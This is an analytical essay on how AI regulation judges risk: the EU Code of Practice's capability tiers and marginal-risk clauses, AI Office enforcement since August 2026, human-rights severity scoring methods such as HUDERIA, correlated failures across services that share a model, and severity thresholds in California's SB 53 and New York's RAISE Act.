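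A conditional tier works better than a ban when the same ability has good and bad uses. A model that understands how viruses spread between cells may help a vaccine laboratory as well as an attacker, and a ban would deny it to both. The Code encourages signatories to develop precise safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening a model's value to medicine, and recognises that this takes more technical effort. A conditional tier also gives companies a commercial reason to make that effort, since better safeguards may let them sell a model they would otherwise have to withhold.

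Safeguards can do much less when the purpose itself is harmful. If a government wants to rank citizens by their social behaviour and punish those at the bottom, making the software more accurate or harder to steal does not remove the objection.

### When no safeguard is good enough

If no available safeguard reduces the risk enough, the conditional tier has the same effect as a ban on that model, at least until someone invents a better one. Under the final Code, signatories may proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they cannot, they must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.

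Restricting access to a model can be enough to make its risk acceptable. Heron's developer might conclude that public access would be too dangerous but that 200 vetted hospitals could use the model safely, because fewer people could misuse it and staff could check every account.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on how the model is released. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can filter answers and close suspicious accounts. Once it has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it can do neither, and users may be able to undo the training that taught the model to refuse. A recall would also achieve little after thousands of people had saved their own copies. Under the Code, safeguards must be robust enough for the way a company plans to distribute the model, so the same model could be acceptable as an online service but unacceptable as a download.

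A model kept off the market still poses some risk, because someone could steal it or the company's own staff could use it. The Code's rule therefore applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it. If a company could not protect a very dangerous model from theft, it would have to pause development until it could.

An earlier version of the Code, *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), proposed that companies state openly where adequate safeguards did not yet exist and specify when they would halt a model's development, withdraw it or delete it. But a company that had met its own conditions for stopping could still continue by improving its safeguards or "through the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis".

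A good argument for that exception is Kaplan and Garrick's view that a risk is only worth judging against the benefit that comes with it. That view would support releasing a somewhat dangerous model that was likely to save many lives. But the exception would also have weakened the commitment when it mattered most, because a company can seek out a high estimate of benefits as easily as a low estimate of harm.

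The final rule on proceeding omits the exception. Benefits could still influence the decision indirectly, because each signatory writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, but it would have to justify those criteria in advance.

### From severity to capability

The drafters also changed what the tiers measure. Under Sub-Measure 9.3 of the first draft, published in November 2024, companies would have sorted a model's dangerous capabilities, dangerous tendencies and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to mark a level at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".

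This wording mixed sources of risk, severity and level of risk. Companies would have sorted sources of risk, such as an ability to find flaws in software, into tiers labelled by severity, but the test for the most important tier was the level of risk. Suppose a model could help someone start a pandemic, but only if that person already had a well-equipped laboratory and ten years' training. The possible harm would be catastrophic, which suggests the highest severity tier, but the risk might still be tolerable because so few people could cause that harm.

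The drafters noticed the difficulty and asked, in an open question beneath the measure, whether "severity" was the best word for levels of "gravity", or whether readers might confuse it with the severity in the Act's definition of risk. They used "gravity" loosely to mean overall seriousness, not the harm to each person. They also asked what the tiers should be and whether a standard was emerging.

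A month later, Oliver and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) replaced "tiers of severity" with risk tiers, and its Measure 4.2 required an unacceptable tier for every systemic risk a company identified. Its drafting principles accordingly called for stricter measures for "higher risk tiers" rather than the first draft's "more significant risks". A third draft followed in March 2025 and the final text in July.

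Measure 4.1 of the final Code no longer requires a company to label any tier unacceptable. The tiers must instead meet three conditions:

- The company defines them in terms of what the model can do. It may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk.
- They are measurable.
- The model has not yet reached at least one of them.

The last condition means that a company must always have a tier above any its models have reached. If a new model reaches the top tier, the company has to write a higher one. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, which gives it and the AI Office some time to prepare.

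This version still has an unacceptable-without-safeguards tier, but only by implication. If a company's framework requires certain safeguards at a tier, and the company may not proceed until the risk is acceptable, then a model at that tier without those safeguards is presumably unacceptable. The first draft would have required companies to say so. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* observes more broadly that the final text gives less detail about what risk frameworks should contain and puts more weight on general principles. The firm suggests that the Commission may be hoping companies will reach a consensus of their own.

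### What the change gained and lost

Capability has a large practical advantage over severity because evaluators can test it before anyone is hurt, whereas they can't run a trial to find out how many people an epidemic would kill. Suppose Heron's developer defines a tier as the ability to help biology students complete a difficult laboratory procedure twice as often as students who have only the internet. Evaluators can recruit two groups of students and compare their success rates, and outsiders can repeat the trial.

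Capability tiers, like ratings based only on severity, avoid some of the disagreement over probability. That disagreement returns when the company has to decide how much protection a tier needs.

A tier defined by what a model can do does not directly state how bad the harm would be. For example, a tier for models that can "find and exploit serious software flaws without help" does not show whether the company is worried about stolen customer records or a failure of the electricity grid. The company chose this ability because of the damage it could lead to, but readers cannot see or challenge its judgement of how severe that damage would be. They also cannot tell whether the top tier for cyberattacks represents as much harm as the top tier for biological weapons.

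A model's risk also depends on its users as well as its capability. If Heron has 1,000 vetted users and an equally capable rival has 500 million anonymous users, the rival probably poses more risk. Samwald and colleagues list the number of users as a possible source of risk, but two models with the same test scores can still be in the same tier even if one has far more users.

The change suits some harms better than others. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four risks and set capability tiers for each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For any other systemic risk they find, signatories may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

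Large-scale discrimination was on the first draft's list of systemic risks but is not one of the four on the final list. Companies must still consider discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights when they look for further risks. Discrimination fits badly into a capability tier because a model does not need remarkable ability to reject qualified applicants unfairly, and a weaker model might do it more often.

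### Where severity remains

The final Code still uses severity elsewhere. Under Measure 3.4, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can express the result as a probability distribution, a grid with percentages and euros, or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". They must then take this analysis into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

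The Code leaves open how much weight the estimate should have. One company might build it into the tiers and another might use it only as background, and both could comply if each justified its approach.

Appendix 1 has a more detailed account of what makes some risks worse than others. Besides the three elements of the legal definition of systemic risk, it lists six characteristics that contribute to it. A risk may:

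- grow with the model's capabilities
- grow with the model's reach
- develop too quickly for safeguards to keep up
- set off other risks in a chain reaction
- cause changes that are difficult or impossible to reverse
- allow a few people or events to do disproportionate damage

Several of these closely resemble the criteria that Klinke and Renn used for their six classes. But the Code uses them to identify systemic risks, not to set tiers. A company should consider whether a harm would be permanent when it decides which risks to assess, but the rules for tiers don't require it to set a lower limit for a permanent harm than for one that engineers could repair within a week.

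A careful company could set a lower limit anyway. The safety margin must suit the risk, and a company could reasonably conclude that an irreversible harm calls for a larger margin. But each company decides this for itself, and a competitor could choose differently.

### Risks that other models already pose

A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what already exists. A developer may argue that its model adds little because an equally dangerous one is already on the market, and some companies' safety policies let them take this into account.

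Suppose Heron's residual risk is 0.2% a year, twice its developer's limit, and a rival's model already poses the same risk. Most would-be attackers need only one such model, so releasing Heron might raise the total from 0.2% to 0.22%, a marginal risk of 0.02%, which is well under the limit. If the developer withheld Heron, it would lose the sales and the public would be barely any safer.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. If ten developers in turn each add 0.02 percentage points, the total risk reaches 0.4%, four times the limit, even though each could truthfully call its own contribution small. The calculation also depends on what the rival does. If the rival fixed or withdrew its model, Heron would go from adding 0.02 percentage points to being the main source of a 0.2% risk, although nothing about Heron had changed.

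The final Code accepts a comparison of this sort in one narrow case. A company does not have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing a weaker model when a stronger one is free. It covers only protection against theft, so the company must still assess the model's other risks. The comparison is also more reliable than one with a rival's online service, which the rival could improve or shut down at any time.

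The AI Office discussed broader marginal-risk clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026, at a meeting of the taskforce it chairs to help companies apply the Code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes clauses for cases in which a company considers advancing its models' capabilities because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. CADE's second summary, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, describes a company that might change its approach to safety for that reason. Both summaries report the Office's position that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

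Digital Magazin (2026), a German trade publication, dates the Office's report on the meeting to 3 August and describes the conditions on evidence and procedure as strict. It reports that a company cannot lower its standards merely by pointing to a competitor, but that the Office has not yet settled on a method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe. Without such a method, the Office will find it hard to tell an exceptional case from ordinary competition. A developer rarely has full access to a rival's test results and has an interest in believing that the rival has been careless.

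### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office's view of these clauses matters more now that it can act on it. The European Commission has said that, for companies that follow the Code, it will focus on checking whether they keep to it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, gain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, the Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU (Mondaq, 2026).

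It began with requests for information. The Commission almost certainly sent the first of them on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers and so had a close view of the process, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak had already reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the Commission's action that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wrote over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

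Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55 of the Act, which requires them to assess and reduce such risks. Borak notes that the requests came after several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

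Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Information alone may not be enough to judge whether a company has put its tiers in the right place. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, because companies partly decide what counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. Nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

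The final Code partly achieves this, since signatories must describe and justify their criteria to the Office, but it does not make those criteria easy to compare. If one developer accepts a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic and another accepts "low" risk, the Office can check whether each has followed its own policy but will struggle to tell which policy is stricter. A common taxonomy would help with that comparison, but it would not lower a limit that was too high. To get such a limit lowered, the Office would have to argue that the company's criteria fail the Code's requirement to keep the risk acceptable, and the Code lets each signatory define "acceptable".

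## How is the severity of harm to human rights judged?

Harms to human rights, such as discrimination, fit badly into capability tiers. The usual way to judge their severity comes from guidance for businesses in general, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie prepared these 31 principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They describe how the UN expects companies of every size to behave, but they are not legally binding.

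### Gravity, number affected and remedy

The commentary on Principle 14 gives three criteria for severity: gravity, the number of people affected, and whether anyone can put the harm right. The commentary, which Global NAPs' web page *Guiding Principle 14* presents alongside governments' plans for applying it, also warns that small firms can do severe harm. The United Nations guide of 2012 gives the example of a firm with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a conflict zone. Such a firm needs stricter checks than its size would suggest.

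Under the guide, a harm can be severe on one criterion alone. Suppose an AI company hands one user's conversations to a government, whose police then torture that user. The harm is severe because torture is grave, even though only one person suffers it.

Multiplying the gravity of a harm by the number of people affected could give a different answer. If torture counted as 1,000 units of harm and a five-minute delay as 0.01, delaying 200,000 people would be twice as bad as torturing one. The usual objection to this method is that human rights belong to each person separately, so the victim's claim is no weaker because the company treated its other users well. Under the rule, a moderate harm can also be severe because it reaches millions of people.

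Under the guide, severity depends on how badly a harm limits people's ability to exercise a right. The guide does not rank the rights themselves. International law treats human rights as indivisible, so an assessor should not assume that every harm to privacy is less severe than every harm to free speech.

"Gross" abuses, which generally include genocide, slavery, torture, prolonged arbitrary detention and systematic discrimination, are a partial exception. The guide advises companies to treat any risk of involvement in these abuses like a risk of involvement in a serious crime, even where no court could hold the companies liable, and always to give it priority.

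### Why severity comes before likelihood

Under Principle 24, companies that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. For example, workers who have been unfairly dismissed may move away to find other jobs, and after a year it may be too late to reinstate them. Companies still have to deal with the less severe harms afterwards.

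The guide gives probability a smaller role than ordinary risk assessment does in deciding which harms to tackle first. Probability may help to set that order in some circumstances, but a low probability is not enough by itself to give a severe harm lower priority. A company that wants to wait must also consider whether it could still remedy the harm later.

One reason for this rule is that the people who run the company are not the victims. The guide defines human-rights risk as the risk to the people a business affects, separate from any risk to the business. Managers who will not suffer the harm can easily persuade themselves that it is too unlikely to need money this year.

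Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional model from earlier sections, can fix only one fault this month. One fault has a 1-in-500 chance of revealing a dissident's identity to a government that tortures its opponents. The other is almost certain to make 20,000 users fill in a form twice. Under Principle 24, the developer should first fix the fault that endangers the dissident.

The rule is harder to defend when a severe harm is very unlikely. Taken literally, it would rank a one-in-a-billion chance of a death above the near-certain loss of someone's home. The guide sets no probability below which a severe harm loses priority, so it doesn't answer Nozick's question of how small a chance of violating a right still matters. A workable reading is that companies should group harms by severity, then rank the harms in each group by likelihood.

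A more serious limitation for designing tiers is that severity in the Guiding Principles is relative. Under the commentary on Principle 24, a company ranks each harm against the others it has found. A week's delay in paying staff would top the list at a software firm that has found nothing worse, but might be near the bottom at a mining company with a record of deaths. This gives each company a list of priorities, but a regulator who wants the same harm to have the same rating everywhere needs a fixed scale.

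### A formula for AI

Leslie, Burr and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed such a scale in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (2021). They wrote it for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council's AI committee was then working out what a treaty on AI might contain. The framework divides the work into a quick preliminary analysis and a fuller impact assessment called HUDERIA.

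The preliminary analysis gives every possible harm a "risk index number":

Severity = gravity + number affected

Risk index number = severity + likelihood

Gravity and likelihood each have four levels:

| Points | Gravity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate or minor: no significant damage to dignity, autonomy or well-being, even for a time | Unlikely |
| 2 | Serious: temporary damage | Possible |
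| 3 | Critical: significant and lasting damage | Likely |
| 4 | Catastrophic: for example death, irreversible injury or loss of liberty | Very likely |

The number of people affected adds 0.5 points for up to 10,000, 1 point for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than a million. The total runs from 2.5 to 10. A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

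At this point, assessors must assume the harm would be as grave as it plausibly could be. Leslie and colleagues justify this with the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act on reasonable grounds for concern without waiting for certainty.

The proposal adds the points because its categories are roughly logarithmic, like the British government's impact scale. If each step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity, adding points is equivalent to multiplying those quantities. The formula is therefore closer to expected harm than it looks, although severity can contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only 4.

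The points also imply a trade-off between the gravity of a harm and the number of people affected. One extra level of gravity adds 1 point, as does moving up two bands in the number of people, which means roughly a hundred times as many. The formula gives a critical harm to 5,000 people the same severity, 3.5 points, as a serious harm to 500,000. Leslie and colleagues intend numbers to have a supplementary role, but the half-point steps still reflect a judgement about how to weigh gravity against numbers, and a different team might have chosen a ratio of ten or a thousand.

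### Scoring a welfare tool

Suppose a welfare agency with 60,000 claimants uses a tool built on Heron to rank claims by how suspicious they look. Staff investigate the highest-ranked claims and may suspend payment during the investigation. The scores below are illustrative.

| Possible harm | Gravity | Number affected | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks members of one ethnic group as more suspicious | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
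| A claimant whose payment stops can't afford medicine and dies | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claimants spend time correcting their records | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

All three harms get the same total and are rated moderate. The number affected is also the same in every row, because this part of the method counts everyone the system could affect, however few of them might suffer a particular harm.

The scoring can even rank a death below an inconvenience because the death is unlikely, which is the outcome the UN guide warns against. A minor harm that is very likely to affect more than a million people scores 7 (high), while an unlikely death in a system that affects up to 10,000 people scores 5.5 (moderate).

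The proposal limits the damage in three ways. If a harm is rated moderate or high despite being unlikely, the team must check with experts and the people affected that its probability really is low. The highest score for any harm determines how thorough the rest of the work should be, so low scores for other harms cannot offset it. If a harm scores 8 or more, the team must ask whether any safeguards could make the risk tolerable or whether it is unacceptable, which resembles the unacceptable-without-safeguards tier in the previous section.

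Some answers stop a project regardless of its score. An agency that cannot show a legal basis for its tool should not go ahead, even if every possible harm scores 2.5. Leslie and colleagues call this a "prohibitive" risk factor, meaning the harm is so severe, widespread or hard to remedy that no available safeguard outweighs it.

The printed method contains a mistake. The text classes a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people as high risk, but the points add up to 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate in the proposal's table. A high rating calls for comprehensive consultation throughout the project, while a moderate one may allow a more targeted approach, so two careful teams could do quite different amounts of work on the same tool.

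### What the fuller assessment adds

The impact assessment follows the Guiding Principles more closely. For each harm, the team and the people at risk discuss how grave it would be, how many people it would affect and how far anyone could restore the victims to their earlier situation. The team considers likelihood only after judging severity, or not at all.

This would rank the death first among the agency's three harms, because it is catastrophic and permanent, and the discrimination second. The time spent on corrections would come last, since Leslie and colleagues give it as an example of a harm that people overcome without difficulty.

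The discussion can also change the ratings. Staff might see a suspended payment as a short delay, while a claimant with no savings knows that one missed payment can lead to eviction. The team also has to reconsider how many people each harm affects. If the ethnic group has 3,000 members in the area, far fewer than 60,000 people face direct discrimination, but the total number harmed would rise if the tool's reputation put others off claiming money they needed.

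The fuller assessment still has a fault, because it can count permanence twice. Its definitions of gravity already separate temporary damage from lasting and irreversible damage, so a permanent injury raises the rating for gravity and then counts again under remedy. To keep the criteria separate, an assessor would have to rate gravity by how bad the injury was at its worst and consider its duration only under remedy.

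In November 2024 the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the HUDERIA methodology. Its four parts are an analysis of the system's context, consultation with the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for reducing them. Assessors consider how grave a harm would be, how many people it would affect, how reversible it would be and how probable it is. The methodology is guidance, and governments may use other methods to meet their duties under the Council's treaty on AI.

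### Degrees of interference

Words such as "serious" and "critical" may not help an assessor much. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, complain that most impact assessments explain severity with near-synonyms like gravity, intensity or magnitude. The 2021 proposal is open to this criticism because its definition of critical harm begins with "critical prejudices or impairments", though it then describes their effects.

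Malgieri and Santos, who teach law at Leiden and Utrecht, trace the problem to two conflicting ways of thinking about rights. Lawyers often ask whether someone has violated a right, and a yes or no doesn't show how severe the violation was. Risk managers ask how much damage followed. The answer can be graded, but this approach works best for financial and health damage and can miss other kinds of harm.

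Suppose the agency's tool ranks a woman as suspicious because of her ethnicity, but an official clears her claim before she loses any money or learns of the ranking. An assessor who measures only damage might record no harm. A lawyer might call the ranking unlawful discrimination, but that alone would not show whether the case was worse than another.

The article therefore measures "interference", which ranges from trivial contact to a clear violation. In its privacy example, staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life, and filming them there interferes more. Filming someone at home through an open window is worse, and filming someone on the toilet is among the most intense interferences. Judges may have to decide where along this range a violation begins, but most people would agree on how to rank these cases.

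To place an interference in the range, Malgieri and Santos use three groups of criteria:

- **What the law indicates.** This includes any ranking of offences in legislation, how long the breach lasted, how widely it spread, whether it was reversible and how many separate rules it broke.
- **How people perceive it.** Assessors ask about the views of society, of the groups most affected and of individuals.
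- **What it does to people's lives.** The effects include lost money, time, health, opportunities and social standing, as well as how many people suffer them and whether they can recover.

For the welfare tool, the first group would raise the rating because a public agency has far more power than a claimant and the bias might break both data-protection and equality law. A fault that lasted two years would also rate worse than one that staff fixed in a week. The second group would add claimants' sense of injustice, and the third would add the rent they could not pay.

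The article acknowledges that each criterion has weaknesses. A company that fails to tell users they may withdraw consent breaks at least four provisions of EU data-protection law, but all four express the same duty, so counting them separately would exaggerate the offence. Perceptions can also mislead. The article cites the Danish Institute for Human Rights on people who feel safe because a platform has promised to anonymise their data, when the method is flawed and strangers can identify them.

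Assessors rate each criterion as low, medium or high. The article calls the criteria "cumulative and additive" but rejects any simple calculation, so assessors must judge the interference as a whole. This avoids a hidden exchange rate like the one in the 2021 formula. But two agencies could both rate the same tool as high for duration, low for lost money and medium for perception, and still reach different overall ratings.

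The article leaves likelihood aside, partly on the grounds that it is easier to quantify. That claim is reasonable for a welfare tool that ranks thousands of claims a month, since auditors can count its errors. It is much less convincing for rare events, such as a government using a chatbot's records to find dissidents.

### The assessment in Article 27

From December 2027, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require many organisations that use AI to make judgements of this kind in a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private providers of public services will have to do one for most types of listed high-risk system they use, as will firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The other rules for listed high-risk uses apply from the same date.

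Before first using the system, the organisation must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

It must then notify the authority that supervises the market. The welfare agency would have to do all this, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits.

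Article 27 has no scale for severity and no limit above which the agency must abandon the tool. It is also slightly unclear about what the agency must assess. Malgieri and Santos point out that the Act defines risk in terms of harm, but Article 27 refers to the "impact on fundamental rights", which seems broader. The woman whom the tool wrongly ranked as suspicious but who lost nothing would probably count under Article 27's wording, but might not under the Act's definition of risk.

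Because the duty falls on users of AI, harms that come from a shared model are also assessed separately. If Heron is biased against one ethnic group and 40 agencies build tools on it, each agency will assess the bias among its own claimants. None of their assessments has to show the total harm, and Article 27 does not require Heron's developer to calculate it.

### Can anyone score a right?

Many human-rights scholars object to measuring the severity of harm to rights, because they see a right as a limit on what others may do to a person, which has no quantity to measure. Malgieri and Santos cite the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose book *The Seductions of Quantification* examines attempts to measure human rights. They also cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who warns against basing rights on risk or harm because a court can find a violation without proof that anyone suffered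 damage.

These scholars also worry that once a violation has a score, managers may look for the easiest way to lower it. Suppose the discrimination in the welfare example could affect 150,000 people. Its total would be 3 + 1.5 + 2 = 6.5, which is rated high. If the agency limited the tool to 90,000 claimants, the total would fall to 6, which is rated moderate. The agency could then do less about the bias, even though it would be just as bad for everyone still exposed to it.

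Leslie and colleagues accept much of this. They state that human-rights risks cannot be reduced to a cost-benefit calculation, and they use their formula only to plan later work. But an official under pressure may ignore that restriction, because a total of 6 is much easier to put in a summary than a discussion with claimants.

The best answer to the objection is that courts already grade interferences with rights. Judges in Europe often have to decide whether a measure is proportionate, meaning that its aim is important enough to justify its effect on people's rights. To do this, they have to decide how serious the interference is.

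Malgieri and Santos collect several rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), on a law requiring telecoms companies to store traffic and location data, the court held that the interference was so serious that only fighting serious crime could justify it. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), on police access to such data, it confirmed that the importance of the aim must match the seriousness of the interference. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it explicitly required "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

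These cases show that grading severity is compatible with taking rights seriously, but they give less support to calculating it with points. A court compares one interference with one aim, gives its reasons in writing and often faces an appeal. It does not add points for discrimination and subtract them because few people were affected. The rulings therefore fit ordered categories with written reasons, as Malgieri and Santos propose, better than they fit a numerical risk index.

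The rulings also do not remove the worry about trade-offs, because courts use a proportionality test to decide when an aim outweighs a right. They show that European law accepts such trade-offs for many rights, including privacy. However, the European Convention on Human Rights allows no exceptions to its bans on torture and slavery, even in a national emergency. A scoring method can respect this by stopping a project that would cause such harms instead of weighing them, as the prohibitive factors in the 2021 proposal could do.

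Supporters of scoring also argue that decision-makers overlook rights that have no score. A manager who sees a figure for the cost of delay and only a paragraph about dignity may act on the figure. Malgieri and Santos go further and call most of the EU's duties to assess risks to rights meaningless without clear criteria. That seems too strong, since a descriptive assessment can still reveal a problem nobody had noticed. But a regulator would struggle to compare descriptions from hundreds of agencies.

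### Rights and the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice offers a partial test of that argument. Its first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but discrimination is not among the four risks that every signatory must now assess. If it was left out because there was no measure for it, the four that remained should be easier to measure.

Comments on the third draft suggest otherwise. Hugging Face, a company that runs a large online library of AI models, accepted only one of the four risks, cyberattacks, without much reservation. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) describes cyberattacks as a concrete risk that developers can measure and reduce, using specific scenarios as a guide. It objects to making the other three compulsory, arguing that they lack an established scientific basis. On harmful manipulation, it points out that the draft let developers define both "harmful" and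 "manipulation", although their commercial interests might conflict with public health.

The company proposed moving the disputed risks to the optional list, at least until a review two years later. It has an interest in lighter duties because many developers who use its library are small and publish their models openly. It did not ask for discrimination or other fundamental rights to become compulsory, so its comments support a shorter compulsory list.

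Discrimination would nevertheless meet its standard better than some of the risks that stayed. Auditors can send a recruitment tool pairs of identical CVs under different names and compare the rejection rates, but no comparable test shows how likely people are to lose control of an advanced model. Difficulty of measurement therefore can't be the whole explanation. The Act's definition of systemic risk probably matters more, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and discrimination doesn't depend on those.

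As a result, organisations that use AI will do much of the work of assessing discrimination, and they need information from developers to do it well. Hugging Face also criticised the third draft because it would have given only public authorities the details of certain evaluations and of how developers had handled personal data in training. It argued that companies that build products on a model need such information to know where they can use the model safely.

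## How should the number of people affected count?

Article 27 of the AI Act requires assessments, but they do not have to include the total number of people whom Heron, the fictional general-purpose model, could harm. That total can be very large because one fault in the model may affect every service built on it.

### One flaw in a thousand hospitals

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI tool to check drug doses. Each tool has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a fault that kills 10 patients before staff notice.

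If every hospital uses a different model and the faults are independent, there is about a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that some hospital loses 10 patients. The chance that two or more do so in the same year is about 1 in 2 million. If all the tools run on Heron and the fault is in Heron, they all fail at once. The chance of this is one in a million per year, but it would kill 10,000 people.

Separate models: 1,000 × 0.000001 × 10 = 0.01 expected deaths a year

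Shared model: 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.01 expected deaths a year

Failures are correlated when one makes another more likely, and the hospitals on Heron are an extreme case. In practice the correlation would be weaker, because hospitals set up their tools differently and a pharmacist at one may catch an error that a pharmacist at another misses. Failures in separate models are not fully independent either, since their developers may have trained them on similar data.

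Sharing a model also has advantages. Heron's developer can afford far more testing than a single hospital can, and may be able to correct a fault everywhere on the same day. If better testing made the fault a tenth as likely, expected deaths would fall to 0.001 a year, although the worst case would still be 10,000 deaths.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) lists ways a fault in an AI system can grow into a larger harm. One is correlation, which the paper illustrates with a hypothetical example: several healthcare providers adopt similar biased models, so the same group of patients is at a disadvantage whichever provider they go to. Another is "accrual", in which small harms add up as more people use a system.

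The number of users matters even when failures are independent. If a chatbot's medical advice kills one user in a million each year, a service with 5,000 users will cause an average of one death every 200 years, and its staff will probably never discover the problem. A service with 500 million users will cause an average of 500 deaths a year.

### Putting numbers on the levels

A severity scale for general-purpose models therefore has to range from one death to hundreds of millions. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a scale with six levels. Their framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely accidents are and how much damage they would do. The figures below are the minimum for each level.

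| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | The 9/11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably a misprint for $400 billion) | 12 million | The Iraq War, Brexit |
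| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 (evidently a misprint) | The Second World War, a pandemic worse than Covid-19 |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | A third world war, an Ebola pandemic with a long incubation period |

The upper limits for deaths come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The multiplication starts at 21:

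Level 1: 21

Level 2: 21 × 34 = 714

Level 3: 714 × 55 = 39,270

Level 4: 39,270 × 89 ≈ 3.5 million

Level 5: 3.5 million × 144 ≈ 500 million

After rounding, each level's upper limit is the next level's minimum. Each step multiplies the harm by a larger factor than the one before, whereas an ordinary logarithmic scale uses the same factor throughout. Wisakanto and colleagues say the growing factor reflects how AI harms can cascade through society. However, they chose the starting point to produce practical bands, so the series is not evidence of how AI disasters grow. The scale also gives little detail near the top, where disasters that kill 4 million and 400 million people are both level 5.

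In most rows of the table, one death is equivalent to $10 million in damage or to 300 people losing their jobs for at least a year. The two odd figures do not fit these rates, which would start level 4 at $400 billion in damage and level 5 at about a billion people out of work. The rates are judgements about how serious each harm is, and a reader who thinks a death is worse than 300 lost jobs would draw the levels differently.

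Scales also differ in which harms they count. Grey and Segerie use a catastrophe threshold of a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, and they count more than deaths. Their examples include mass unemployment and surveillance by authoritarian governments as well as the Black Death. A count of people "affected" is therefore hard to interpret unless the scale specifies what happens to them.

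### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American state laws use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

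- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

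SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk, and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

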